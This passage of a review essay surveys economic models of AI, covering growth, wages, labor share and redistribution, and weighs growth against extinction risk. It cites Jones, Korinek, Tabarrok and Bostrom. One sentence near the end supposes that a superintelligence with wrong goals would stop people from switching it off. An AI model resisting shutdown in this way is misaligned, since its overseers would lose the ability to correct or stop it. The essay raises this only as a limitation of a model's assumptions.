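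Other inputs give a much larger estimate. *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.06 percentage points of extra growth a year with one of 0.7 to 1.2 points, based on Anthropic's data about how people use AI. The second is about 16 times as large, although both use Hulten's rule and find that AI reaches 18% to 20% of wages. Adhikari attributes the gap to different estimates of how much AI speeds up work. In experiments, people work 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI, while the usage data suggest 9 to 12 times as fast.

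Speed may explain only part of the difference. Working ten times as fast saves 90% of the time, which is only about three times Acemoglu's 27%. His second step, which excludes 77% of the exposed tasks, probably explains much of the rest. The usage data may also overstate the typical gain, since people tend to use a chatbot for tasks it does well.

Hulten's rule is accurate only for fairly small changes, and it doesn't show who gets the gain. A 20% cost saving counts the same whether AI helps a bookkeeper or replaces her. Acemoglu, who looked at distribution separately, expects AI to widen the gap between capital and labor income but to raise inequality among workers less than earlier automation did, because the tasks exposed to AI are spread more evenly across groups.

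He also warns that AI could appear to raise GDP by 2% while leaving people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72% of their consumption, if much of the new activity consists of manipulative advertising, addictive social media and cyberattacks. He calls this calculation very speculative.

### Explosive growth and weak links

The enormous estimates come from models in which AI stops the number of people available to work from limiting growth. A country can use its output to build more machines but not more workers, and an extra machine adds less when there is nobody to run it. If AI and robots could do all the work, some of their output could be used to build more of them, which would raise output further. If AI also did the research, a richer economy could pay for more of it, which would improve the machines and make the economy richer again.

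Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed the arguments and found that growth models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. They still think explosive growth this century is only "about as likely as not", even if AI automates nearly everything. They are cautious because there are many arguments against it, and because the prediction applies the models far outside the conditions in which economists have seen them work.

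The best-developed reply concerns weak links, meaning essential tasks that stay slow while everything around them speeds up. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary draft by two Stanford economists, begin with an extreme case. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that now make up a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Then:

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

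The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Every task is essential when σ is below 1, and at zero the tasks go together in fixed proportions, like engines and car bodies.

| Elasticity σ | Gain from infinitely productive software (2% of GDP) | Gain from infinitely productive AI in a third of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
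| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity at half of all the work people do, which accounts for about a third of GDP, would raise output by only about 18%. But the table also shows that raising the elasticity from 0.25 to 0.75 makes the gain 17 times as large, with the same technology.

Their full model adds research. New ideas improve machines, so firms automate more tasks, output rises, and part of it pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti run this loop at two speeds:

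- If AI continues the pattern of US private business since 1950, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do at the same task. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075.
- If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, the gap is 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

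Infinite income is impossible, so the equations must stop describing the economy at some point before that. They do show when growth would keep accelerating. This depends on the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ:

Φ = (λ ÷ (1 − φ)) × (θL + θK × sK ÷ (1 − sK))

The first part measures how much extra research spending eventually adds to the stock of ideas. θL and θK measure how much better new ideas make people and machines at their tasks, and sK is the capital share. Growth settles at a steady rate when Φ is below 1 and explodes when Φ is above 1. Jones and Tonetti get a Φ of 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. Even at 2.06, the explosion takes about 40 years, because firms have to automate the weak links first.

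The historical evidence behind these speeds is shaky. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate was half the rate implied by ChatGPT's answers, their minimum estimate for the gap in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and most of the machines' advantage could disappear.

In the model, the long-run split between workers and owners depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. The capital share rises to 100% if machines can eventually do everything, but falls to zero if 3% of tasks always need people, because machines then produce so much, so cheaply, that nearly all spending goes to the work only people can do. In this second case, growth drops to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. In an intermediate case, where human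 tasks dwindle but never quite disappear, the capital share stays a little above a third.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to weak links. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), written after a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor expects automation to come much earlier and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Past data cannot rule out this prediction, since they contain no example of a machine that does general cognitive work.

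But a faster AI would still need to test its ideas in the world. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* summarizes work by the economist Ben Jones, who finds that physical experiments, regulatory approval and adoption would slow innovation even if intelligence were unlimited. Amodei lists much the same limits.

### How the task-based model works

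*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to model both growth and distribution. The Anthropic Institute published it, and Anthropic, as an AI company, has a stake in the subject, but the paper assigns no probabilities to its scenarios. It covers the United States up to 2030 and compares each scenario with an economy that has no AI and grows 2% a year.

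Korinek and colleagues divide workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, who hold management, professional, sales and office jobs, make up 62% of the total, and AI affects only their tasks. Everyone else, such as builders, electricians and cleaners, does work that AI cannot do. The model then goes like this:

1. The cheaper factor does each task. If a person reviews a contract for $30 and an AI system does it for $20, the firm uses AI.
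2. The payment for that contract moves from wages to capital. The worker loses $30 whether AI costs $20 or $29, but in the second case the economy saves only $1. Economists call this "so-so automation".
3. Demand for cognitive labor falls. This can happen even when AI only assists, because people can do the same work in less time. Cheaper work attracts more orders, but in the model these use up only about half of the time saved. New tasks for people offset some of the loss.
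4. Firms want more computers and data centers than the economy can quickly supply, so capital earns a higher return.
5. Some cognitive workers lose their jobs and look for work in the other group. This takes time, because an unemployed software engineer cannot become an electrician overnight. Cognitive wages also adjust slowly, so firms lay off people whom they would have kept at lower pay.

Korinek and colleagues use Hulten's rule for intuition and exact equations for their results. In their middle scenario, AI can affect 30% of tasks in 2030, firms use it 40% of the times those tasks come up, and each use brings a gain of 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or about 57%. Labor accounts for 60% of costs, so productivity rises by roughly 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%.

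Research adds very little to growth in this model. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. Extra research makes people more productive but does not automate more tasks, so the model leaves out the feedback loop that produces explosive growth. The extreme scenario has fast growth because it assumes that AI takes over a lot of cognitive work within four years.

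### Why workers gain in the long run but may not by 2030

For small changes, the productivity gain in this model has to go to wages or to the return on capital:

(labor share × rise in wages) + (capital share × rise in the rental price of capital) = productivity gain

Economists usually assume that, in the long run, investors can always build more machines. They keep building while capital earns an unusually high return, until the return falls back to normal. The second term is then zero, and the whole productivity gain goes into wages. More machines also make the remaining human tasks more valuable, just as an extra truck makes a driver more useful when drivers are scarce.

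The capital stock may not have time to adjust by 2030. The key number is the elasticity of capital supply, the percentage by which the capital stock grows for each 1% rise in the price of renting it. Korinek and colleagues use a value of 3 and also report results for other values.

| Elasticity of capital supply | Average wage, substantial scenario | Average wage, extreme scenario | Labor share, extreme scenario |
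|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6% | −9.2% | 41.2% |
| 3 | +2.1% | +9.7% | 45.2% |
| 6 | +3.7% | +18.3% | 46.9% |
| Unlimited | +5.6% | +30.1% | 49.1% |

The wage figures are for 2030, relative to an economy without AI. If capital is scarce enough, the average wage falls even though the economy is richer. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that a value of 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would suggest. They chose it because AI mostly needs computing equipment, which companies can finance on world markets and build in a year or two. If chips or electricity run short, the lower values are more realistic.

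Workers do not regain their old share of income even when the supply of capital is unlimited. In the extreme scenario, wages rise a lot, but owners' income rises faster because the economy has 82% more capital, all earning the normal return. The labor share therefore still falls to 49%.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The three scenarios differ in how much work AI does, how much it improves that work, and how often it replaces people instead of helping them. In the table, "above" and "below" are relative to an economy without AI.

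| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all labor tasks that AI performs or assists | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP | – | 1.6% above | 8.3% above | 32.4% above |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages | – | 0.4% above | 0.3% below | 11.5% below |
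| Wages in other occupations | – | 1.1% above | 5.9% above | 33.6% above |
| Total capital income | – | 3.1% above | 18.9% above | 81.4% above |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate, and most people would hardly notice it. The substantial scenario would bring faster growth than in any year of the 1990s technology boom. It would also lower the labor share by four points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. The median answers to the paper's survey of US adults imply roughly this second scenario.

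Some of the extra GDP comes from a larger capital stock rather than greater efficiency. In the substantial scenario, productivity rises by only 3.1%, and a 14% increase in capital accounts for most of the remaining GDP gain. As Acemoglu points out, extra investment comes out of consumption, so GDP can overstate how well off people are.

In the extreme scenario, owners as a group receive the whole increase in income. Workers get 45.2% of an economy that is 1.324 times as large as it would be without AI. Their income is 0.452 × 1.324 ≈ 0.60, the same as they would have received otherwise. Owners get the other 54.8%, or 0.548 × 1.324 ≈ 0.73, which is about 81% more than the 0.40 they would have had. The average wage of people with jobs is 9.7% higher, but fewer people have jobs, so total labor income hardly changes.

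Whether cognitive workers lose mainly through lower wages or through unemployment depends on how fast their wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjust immediately, they fall to 42% below the no-AI level, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed. If wages adjust very slowly, they are 2.8% above that level, but 24% of cognitive workers are unemployed. Low unemployment would therefore be weak evidence that cognitive workers were doing well.

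### How much growth workers need to break even

The same arithmetic gives a general rule. If the labor share falls from an old value to a new one, labor income stays the same when:

new share × new output = old share × old output

Dividing both sides by the new share and by old output gives the required growth:

rise in output needed = (old share ÷ new share) − 1

"Old output" means what the economy would have produced without AI, not what it produces today. If the labor share falls from 60% to 50%, AI has to raise output by 20% for workers to break even. If it falls to 10%, output has to be six times as large. Workers almost break even in the extreme scenario, where the labor share falls to 45.2%, because that requires 33% more output (60 ÷ 45.2 − 1) and GDP is 32% higher.

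Alex Tabarrok, an economist who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Tyler Cowen, uses this rule to argue that rapid growth would make redistribution affordable. In his post there, *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), he compares three views of the next ten years, starting from a labor share of 60% and growth of 2% without AI.

| View | Annual growth | Labor share after ten years | Transfer that keeps total labor income at its no-AI level |
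|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic economist, based on Acemoglu | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP |
| Optimistic economist | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| Techno-optimist, based on Amodei | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP |

In the last row, workers receive less than a quarter of all income, but a transfer of about 5% of GDP makes up for their smaller share because the economy is more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. This result depends on displacement and growth happening together. If the labor share fell to 22.9% and growth reached only 5%, the transfer would have to be about 22% of GDP.

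Korinek and colleagues describe a less drastic example of this problem. In it, AI has the reach and productivity of the substantial scenario but disrupts workers as much as in the extreme one, and capital is scarce. GDP is 7.2% higher, but protecting cognitive workers' income would take 84% of the gain. So Tabarrok's argument is strongest if AI is very productive and weakest if AI is only just good enough to replace people.

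Keeping total labor income steady also doesn't help the workers who lose. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers would have received about 37% of output without AI, and AI lowers their total pay by 31%. That loss equals about 12% of GDP without AI, or 9% of the larger GDP with AI. Other workers gain nearly as much, so total labor income hardly changes. Korinek and colleagues find that restoring cognitive workers' income would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20% ahead, but they write that transfers on this scale in response to technological change "have no precedent".

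Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, replies that this makes the problem look too hard, for three reasons:

- Many occupations can shrink without layoffs. Accountants retire, and young people train as nurses instead. He concedes that this would not help much by 2030.
- Governments can tax consumption more and labor less. At a labor share of 45%, he estimates that each dollar moved in this way makes workers 55 cents better off.
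- Governments have paid large sums before. US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and Britain's compensation to slaveowners after abolition cost about 5% of GDP.

The point about retirement is good if the change takes ten years or more. The tax shift would help people who still have jobs, but someone who has lost a job pays no tax on wages and would pay more for groceries. Tabarrok accepts that the unemployed would need direct payments. The British example shows that a government can find 5% of GDP, but not that it will give the money to those who most need it. The example is worrying for workers, since the money went to wealthy and well-connected owners and the people they had enslaved got nothing.

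### Gains and losses among different kinds of workers

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, divide workers by what they do in relation to AI. In their model, people build AI, and it can replace some workers but not others:

- Workers whom AI can replace, such as routine coders and translators, cannot earn more than it costs to have AI do the same work. As AI gets cheaper, their wages fall.
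- Workers who build AI can also work elsewhere, so other employers have to match what AI companies pay. Their wages rise faster than GDP.
- Workers who neither build AI nor compete with it, such as nurses and managers, see their wages rise in line with GDP.

While firms are still switching to AI, the ratio of builders' wages to replaceable workers' wages depends only on how productive AI is, not on how many people are in each group. Retraining half of the translators as engineers would therefore help those who switched but not narrow the wage gap.

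Jackson and Kanik also show that the tax rate needed depends on the government's goal. If it wants only to keep replaceable workers at their old standard of living, the tax rate on AI builders first rises and later falls, because a smaller share of a growing income is enough. If it wants those workers to share equally in the gains, the rate has to keep rising. Tabarrok's calculations use a goal between these two, which is to keep labor income growing as it would have without AI.

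Jackson and Kanik's model has no separate owners of capital, so in a competitive market all income goes to workers, and the model cannot be used to study changes in the labor share. They also consider a monopoly, which charges more for AI and so slows its spread. Replaceable workers then lose less, but the economy is smaller, and in the early years the monopoly's profits are too small to compensate these workers.

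### An economy that no longer needs labor

Most of the models so far leave some essential work for people. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, ask what happens if that stops being true. In their model, production needs physical machines and instructions for running them:

output = F(physical capital, G(human thought, AI))

As long as AI is a tool, production requires both human thought and AI, and people keep a substantial share of income. Later, AI can do some essential tasks alone. Once it can do all of them, people can still contribute to production, but they are no longer necessary.

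At that point the scarce input is hardware. AI software is easy to copy, but every copy needs a computer to run on, and physical work needs robots. Growiec and colleagues expect hardware owners' share of income to rise toward 100%. Wealth is spread much less evenly than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, US income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and ownership of public stocks more than 0.9.

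A falling labor share does not by itself show what wages will be. According to Agrawal and colleagues, the economist Pascual Restrepo finds that wages may move toward the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. A carpenter can still earn a good living if an hour of computing that replaces the carpenter costs $100, but not if it costs $1.

Under the break-even rule, if workers receive 2% of income, output must be 30 times its no-AI level for them to earn as much as they would have without AI. That would take about 45 years if AI raised growth from 2% to 10% a year.

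Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explains why the past may be a poor guide to how income will be split between workers and owners. Capital and labor have needed each other, so when the rich accumulated more machines, the return on each machine fell and wages rose. Advanced AI and robots would probably change this, because new machines would no longer need people to run them.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht objects that a labor share of zero requires extreme assumptions. Either machines can perfectly replace people in every task, or capital keeps growing faster than labor without limit. The second can happen only if the return on capital always covers depreciation and what savers want in exchange for waiting. Otherwise people stop adding machines, and the labor share stops falling.

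This is a good objection to a share of exactly zero, but much of the concern does not depend on the share falling that far. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* notes that the labor share could settle below 5%, or that most of it could go to a few top entertainers. In either case, most people would depend on inheritance, investments or transfers. Ordinary people can avoid this outcome only if they keep doing work that customers want and machines cannot supply. In Jones and Tonetti's model, workers eventually receive almost all income if humans still do an essential 3% of tasks.

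If no such remainder exists, Tabarrok's tax shift also stops working. At a labor share of 5%, even abolishing all labor taxes could give workers at most 5% of GDP. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood warn that rich countries get most of their tax revenue from labor income, which may shrink just when redistribution is most needed. Growiec and colleagues think only policies that target capital would reduce inequality for long. They favor giving everyone a stake in capital or taxing it to fund a universal basic income.

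### What the models leave out

Korinek and colleagues assume no rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. The assumption matters a lot in the extreme scenario, where wages outside cognitive work rise by a third because AI cannot do that work, and those raises keep total labor income from falling. If robots could do the work of builders and electricians, the raises might not happen, and displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into. Tabarrok ran the paper's scenarios over ten years and found that only the modest one required a net transfer to labor as a whole. But ten years extends well past the period for which Korinek and colleagues thought their assumption about robots was safe.

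The model also leaves out large differences within the two groups. Every cognitive worker earns the same wage, whether a junior illustrator or a hospital manager, and a displaced worker who finds a job in the other group immediately earns that group's full wage. But Korinek and colleagues cite studies in which displaced workers who found new jobs earned 10% to 20% less. The model also doesn't account for the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less, which could lead to further job losses.

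The economists who reviewed a draft of the paper disagreed about its other flaws, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* Some doubted that the exposed occupations would shrink at all. Others considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, or thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one thought the paper might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress, and correcting for that would make growth faster in every scenario.

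Politics is mostly missing too. A transfer of 9% of GDP is affordable in the extreme scenario, but the model has no voters, lobbyists or governments to decide whether anyone pays it. Owners whose income had risen by 81% would have a reason to resist the tax and more money to resist it with.

The models that estimate wages and labor shares all leave out catastrophes. Korinek and colleagues list catastrophic risk among their omissions, and Growiec and colleagues limit their main conclusion to AI that is aligned with human goals. The weak links that slow growth may also make a disaster more likely, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might add little to GDP, but someone could still use it to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

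## Calculations that weigh abundance against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who wrote about weak links with Tonetti, uses a model to ask how large a risk of killing everyone would be worth taking in exchange for much faster growth. The model leaves out wages. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024.

### Jones's rule

In the model, people can switch AI on and later switch it off. While it is on, consumption per person grows by g a year, and each year there is a probability δ that AI kills everyone. Once it is off, the survivors keep their higher consumption forever, and both the growth and the risk stop. The only decision is how many years, T, to leave it on. The rule follows in four steps:

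1. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT).
2. Expected welfare is that probability multiplied by u(c), the utility (well-being) a person gets from a year at consumption c. Being dead counts as zero.
3. One more year of AI costs δ × u(c), because it risks everything people have. It adds g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the extra utility from one more dollar.
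4. Dividing both by c × u′(c) shows that AI is worth running for another year as long as:

δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c))

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A typical US figure for the value of a 40-year-old's life is $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years that person might still live. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. The size of the population and the weight people give to the future cancel out, because they multiply the loss and the benefit equally.

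AI therefore has to raise consumption by at least 6% a year to be worth running if the yearly extinction risk is 1%, and by at least 12% if the risk is 2%.

Jones generously assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year; US growth has averaged about 2% for 150 years. The results depend on risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. The table shows the best choice when the yearly risk is 1%.

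| Risk aversion γ | Years AI runs | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable to them, so the gamble eventually stops being worthwhile. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, this happens when v reaches 10. Under log utility, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. With a γ of 2, v rises almost in proportion to consumption, so consumption has to grow by only 57%.

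If the yearly risk of extinction is above about 1.7%, people should never switch AI on, whatever their risk aversion. At 2%, for example, the loss in the first year is 12% and the gain is only 10%.

Log utility also has the odd implication that making AI safer can raise the total risk of extinction. If engineers cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, the optimal choice under log utility would be to run AI for 140 years instead of 40, and the total risk would rise from 33% to 50%. People would be accepting that risk to become more than a million times richer, which is a good reason to doubt that log utility describes what people want at such extremes.

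### Why even infinite wealth is worth little

When γ is above 1, consumption can raise utility only up to a limit. If γ is 2 and today's average US consumption is set to 1, yearly utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. Utility is then 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles, 6.9 if it rises tenfold and 7 if it becomes infinite. Extinction would remove all 6 of a person's current yearly utility, while infinite consumption would add only 1. In slides from July 2025, Jones says that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, and that people who are already well off need more years in which to enjoy what they have.

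In Jones's second model, people decide once whether to adopt AI, and adopting it brings a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and life expectancy is 100 years. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
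|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With a γ of 2, infinite wealth justifies only about two percentage points more risk than 10% growth does. With log utility (a γ of 1) or a lower γ, it justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that result unappealing and points out that much of economics assumes a γ above 1. So the 100% annual growth Andreessen hopes for would do little to strengthen the case for taking the risk, unless the value people get from extra consumption falls unusually slowly as they grow richer.

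New products could raise the ceiling, though, according to an argument by Trammell mentioned in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024), which summarises and extends the model. Someone with unlimited money today can buy medicines that no amount of money could have bought a thousand years ago. If AI keeps inventing things worth having, extra wealth might stay valuable for longer than Jones's formula implies.

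### What longer lives change

The most valuable of those inventions would probably be medical. In the table, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29% at a γ of 2, far more than infinite wealth does. A longer life adds years at the same level of well-being, so the ceiling does not limit its value.

Most of the increase comes from a lower discount rate. Jones discounts future welfare by 2% a year, half of which reflects the chance of dying. If AI halves the death rate, the discount falls to 1.5%, and a steady stream of well-being becomes worth a third more. An extinction risk of 25% would cancel that gain, since 0.75 × 4/3 = 1. Jones treats death from cancer and death from AI as equally bad for the person who dies, so a lower risk of one can make up for a higher risk of the other.

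The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this reasoning much further. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the people alive now and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it at once then raises life expectancy as long as:

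(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. But that limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If the technology added only 20 years, the same formula would give 33%.

Bostrom's more careful versions of the calculation allow for discounting, for diminishing returns to extra years, and for safety research that lowers the risk over time. In many of them, the best course is for developers to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because he expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the real system. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic complains that the calculation leaves out nearly all the moral and practical problems, and that people will quote it as a case for acceleration anyway. Bostrom replies that he would not endorse this view all things considered, and that he is studying one part of a complicated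 ethical question at a time.

### Who would take the gamble, and who would gain

Jones's model gives everyone the same consumption, but he points out that people's circumstances should affect how much risk they accept. An extra thousand dollars matters more to a poor person, so poor people should be more willing to gamble for much higher living standards. With a γ of 2 and growth of 10%, his formula gives these limits:

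| Consumption relative to the US average | Value of a year of life, in years of average consumption for that person | Highest acceptable yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.5 | 4% |
| Average | 6 | 1.7% |
| Double | 13 | 0.8% |

Under log utility, the limits differ much less, ranging from 1.9% to 1.5%. The rich and the poor therefore disagree strongly only if extra consumption loses value quickly. Jones said in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* that big gains in living standards could make poorer countries more tolerant of AI's risks.

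That assumes the poor receive the gains. The following example, which is not from Jones's paper, applies his rule to a single person. Suppose a year of life is worth six years of consumption and the yearly risk is 1%. The person's own consumption must then grow by more than an extra 6% a year to justify the risk. If AI raises average consumption by 10% a year but this person's by only 2%, the gamble is a bad one for them, because they face the same risk of death as everyone else but receive much less of the gain.

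In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, total labor income hardly changes. A person living on an average share of it would gain nothing, so no yearly risk above zero would be acceptable to them. If governments shared the gains widely enough, the same risk could become a reasonable gamble for people who would otherwise reject it.

Owners do not automatically favor the gamble either. With a γ of 2, a shareholder who already consumes twice the average needs growth of more than 13% a year to accept it. But an owner whose income soars may well get that much growth, while an office worker does not get the much lower growth they would need.

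The same applies to medicine, where longer lives justify a larger risk only for people who will get the treatments. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch. By his formula, if AI added 20 years to every life, someone with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 67%, and someone with 60 years left should accept up to 25%. He also argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favor an earlier launch, but this is much less convincing if they would have to wait for the benefits or never get them.

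### How much to spend on reducing the risk

People can pay to make AI safer instead of either accepting a given risk or giving up the technology. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts with a comparison to the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Jones thinks many experts consider the risk from AI over the next decade at least that large, which suggests spending a comparable amount to reduce it. He admits that the comparison is limited, because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to spend on it.

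A calculation based on the value of life gives a similar result. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person. That would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year for 20 years, if the spending removed the whole risk.

Since it probably would not, Jones adds the effectiveness of the spending:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

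Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests at least 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk, and 180 years of consumption for the value of an average American's remaining life. Multiplying these gives 1.8%, so spending about 1.8% of GDP to reduce the risk could be right.

His full model gives a much larger figure. It assumes a 1% risk that arrives in ten years. Spending could eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, even if people care nothing about future generations. If they care modestly about those generations, the figure rises to 29.5%.

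Because nobody knows the true inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0% to 2% and the other inputs over wide ranges. The best amount to spend on safety averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. But it was zero in a third of them, usually because the risk was very small or the money did little to reduce it. For example, if safety spending were only a fifth as effective as Jones's main case assumes, people would do better to spend nothing.

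In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Even 1% of US GDP would be more than $310 billion a year. The paper makes a good case for spending much more than we do if useful projects exist, but it has no evidence on what such projects achieve. Its formula for effectiveness also assumes that each extra dollar does less than the one before, so the first dollars look the most effective. This assumption may be wrong if safety research needs a large investment before it produces anything useful.

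Jones's calculation also does not determine who should pay for safety research. He suggests funding it with a tax on the chips used to train and run AI. AI companies might pass some of the tax on to customers, but it would at least charge the people who create the risk and benefit most from the technology.

### Invented inputs

Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". This is a serious problem because a 1% risk can justify 40 years of AI and a 2% risk none. Expert estimates cannot settle the question, because they differ widely and usually give a total probability rather than a yearly one. Interest rates do not settle it either, because they reflect both expectations of growth and fears of extinction. The spending paper has the same weakness. In his July 2025 slides, Jones made the risk ten times smaller and the effectiveness ten times larger, which left the answer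 at exactly 1.8%.

The growth figure is uncertain too, and Jones expects that an AI powerful enough to bring 10% growth is also the kind most likely to be dangerous. The weak links that Jones later described make the trade look worse because they delay the gains but not the risk. If AI added only 5% a year in the early years, at a yearly risk of 1%, it would fail the 6% test.

In the simple model, all growth also comes from AI. Houlden added ordinary growth of 2% a year whenever AI is off and let the risk unfold over time. At a yearly risk of 1% and a γ of 1.01, the best length of time to run AI fell from 37 years to 15. A six-month pause helped in some of Houlden's cases and hurt in others, depending on how much safer AI became in the meantime. The largest gain was about 3% of the value of the future, and the losses were around 0.4%.

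A more basic assumption is that people can switch AI off when the risk is no longer worth taking. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would stop them from doing so. Jones's second model avoids this assumption by making the decision permanent, so its limits are probably more useful.

The most detailed modification, Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), reaches much stricter conclusions. It compares a world that grows 1.75% a year under human control with one in which AI takes over and the economy grows much faster. If the economy grows 30% a year under AI and the discount rate is 3%, they find that the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is about 45% under log utility, 0.28% at a γ of 1.5 and 0.001% at a γ of 2. They conclude that the world is spending alarmingly little on AI safety.

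The general pattern supports Jones, but the very low acceptable risks depend on an implausible scale for consumption. The published results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times the minimum for survival, as if someone on $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. At a γ of 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's paper. Using Jones's value and leaving everything else unchanged would raise the acceptable risk from 0.001% to about 8%.

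### The value of future people

Extinction would also prevent all future generations from being born. People who care a lot about this should usually accept less risk. In Jones's second model, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk for infinite wealth from 7.1% to 3.1% at a γ of 2. If people did not discount the future at all, the acceptable risk would fall to zero.

But if AI also halves the death rate, more concern for the future raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The risk rises because Jones adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. With births per person unchanged, fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and a low discount rate gives those extra people great weight. Someone who wants humanity to have a long future could reasonably reject a 91% chance of ending it, however many people might live in the other 9% of cases.

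In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) tried other ways to value population, assuming infinite wealth and an increase in population growth from 1% to 2%. The acceptable risk of extinction was 52% when every additional person counted equally, 36% when welfare rose with the logarithm of population, and 8% when additional people counted for still less. Jones's original version gave 30%. These differences come from moral assumptions, so better forecasts of AI could not remove them.

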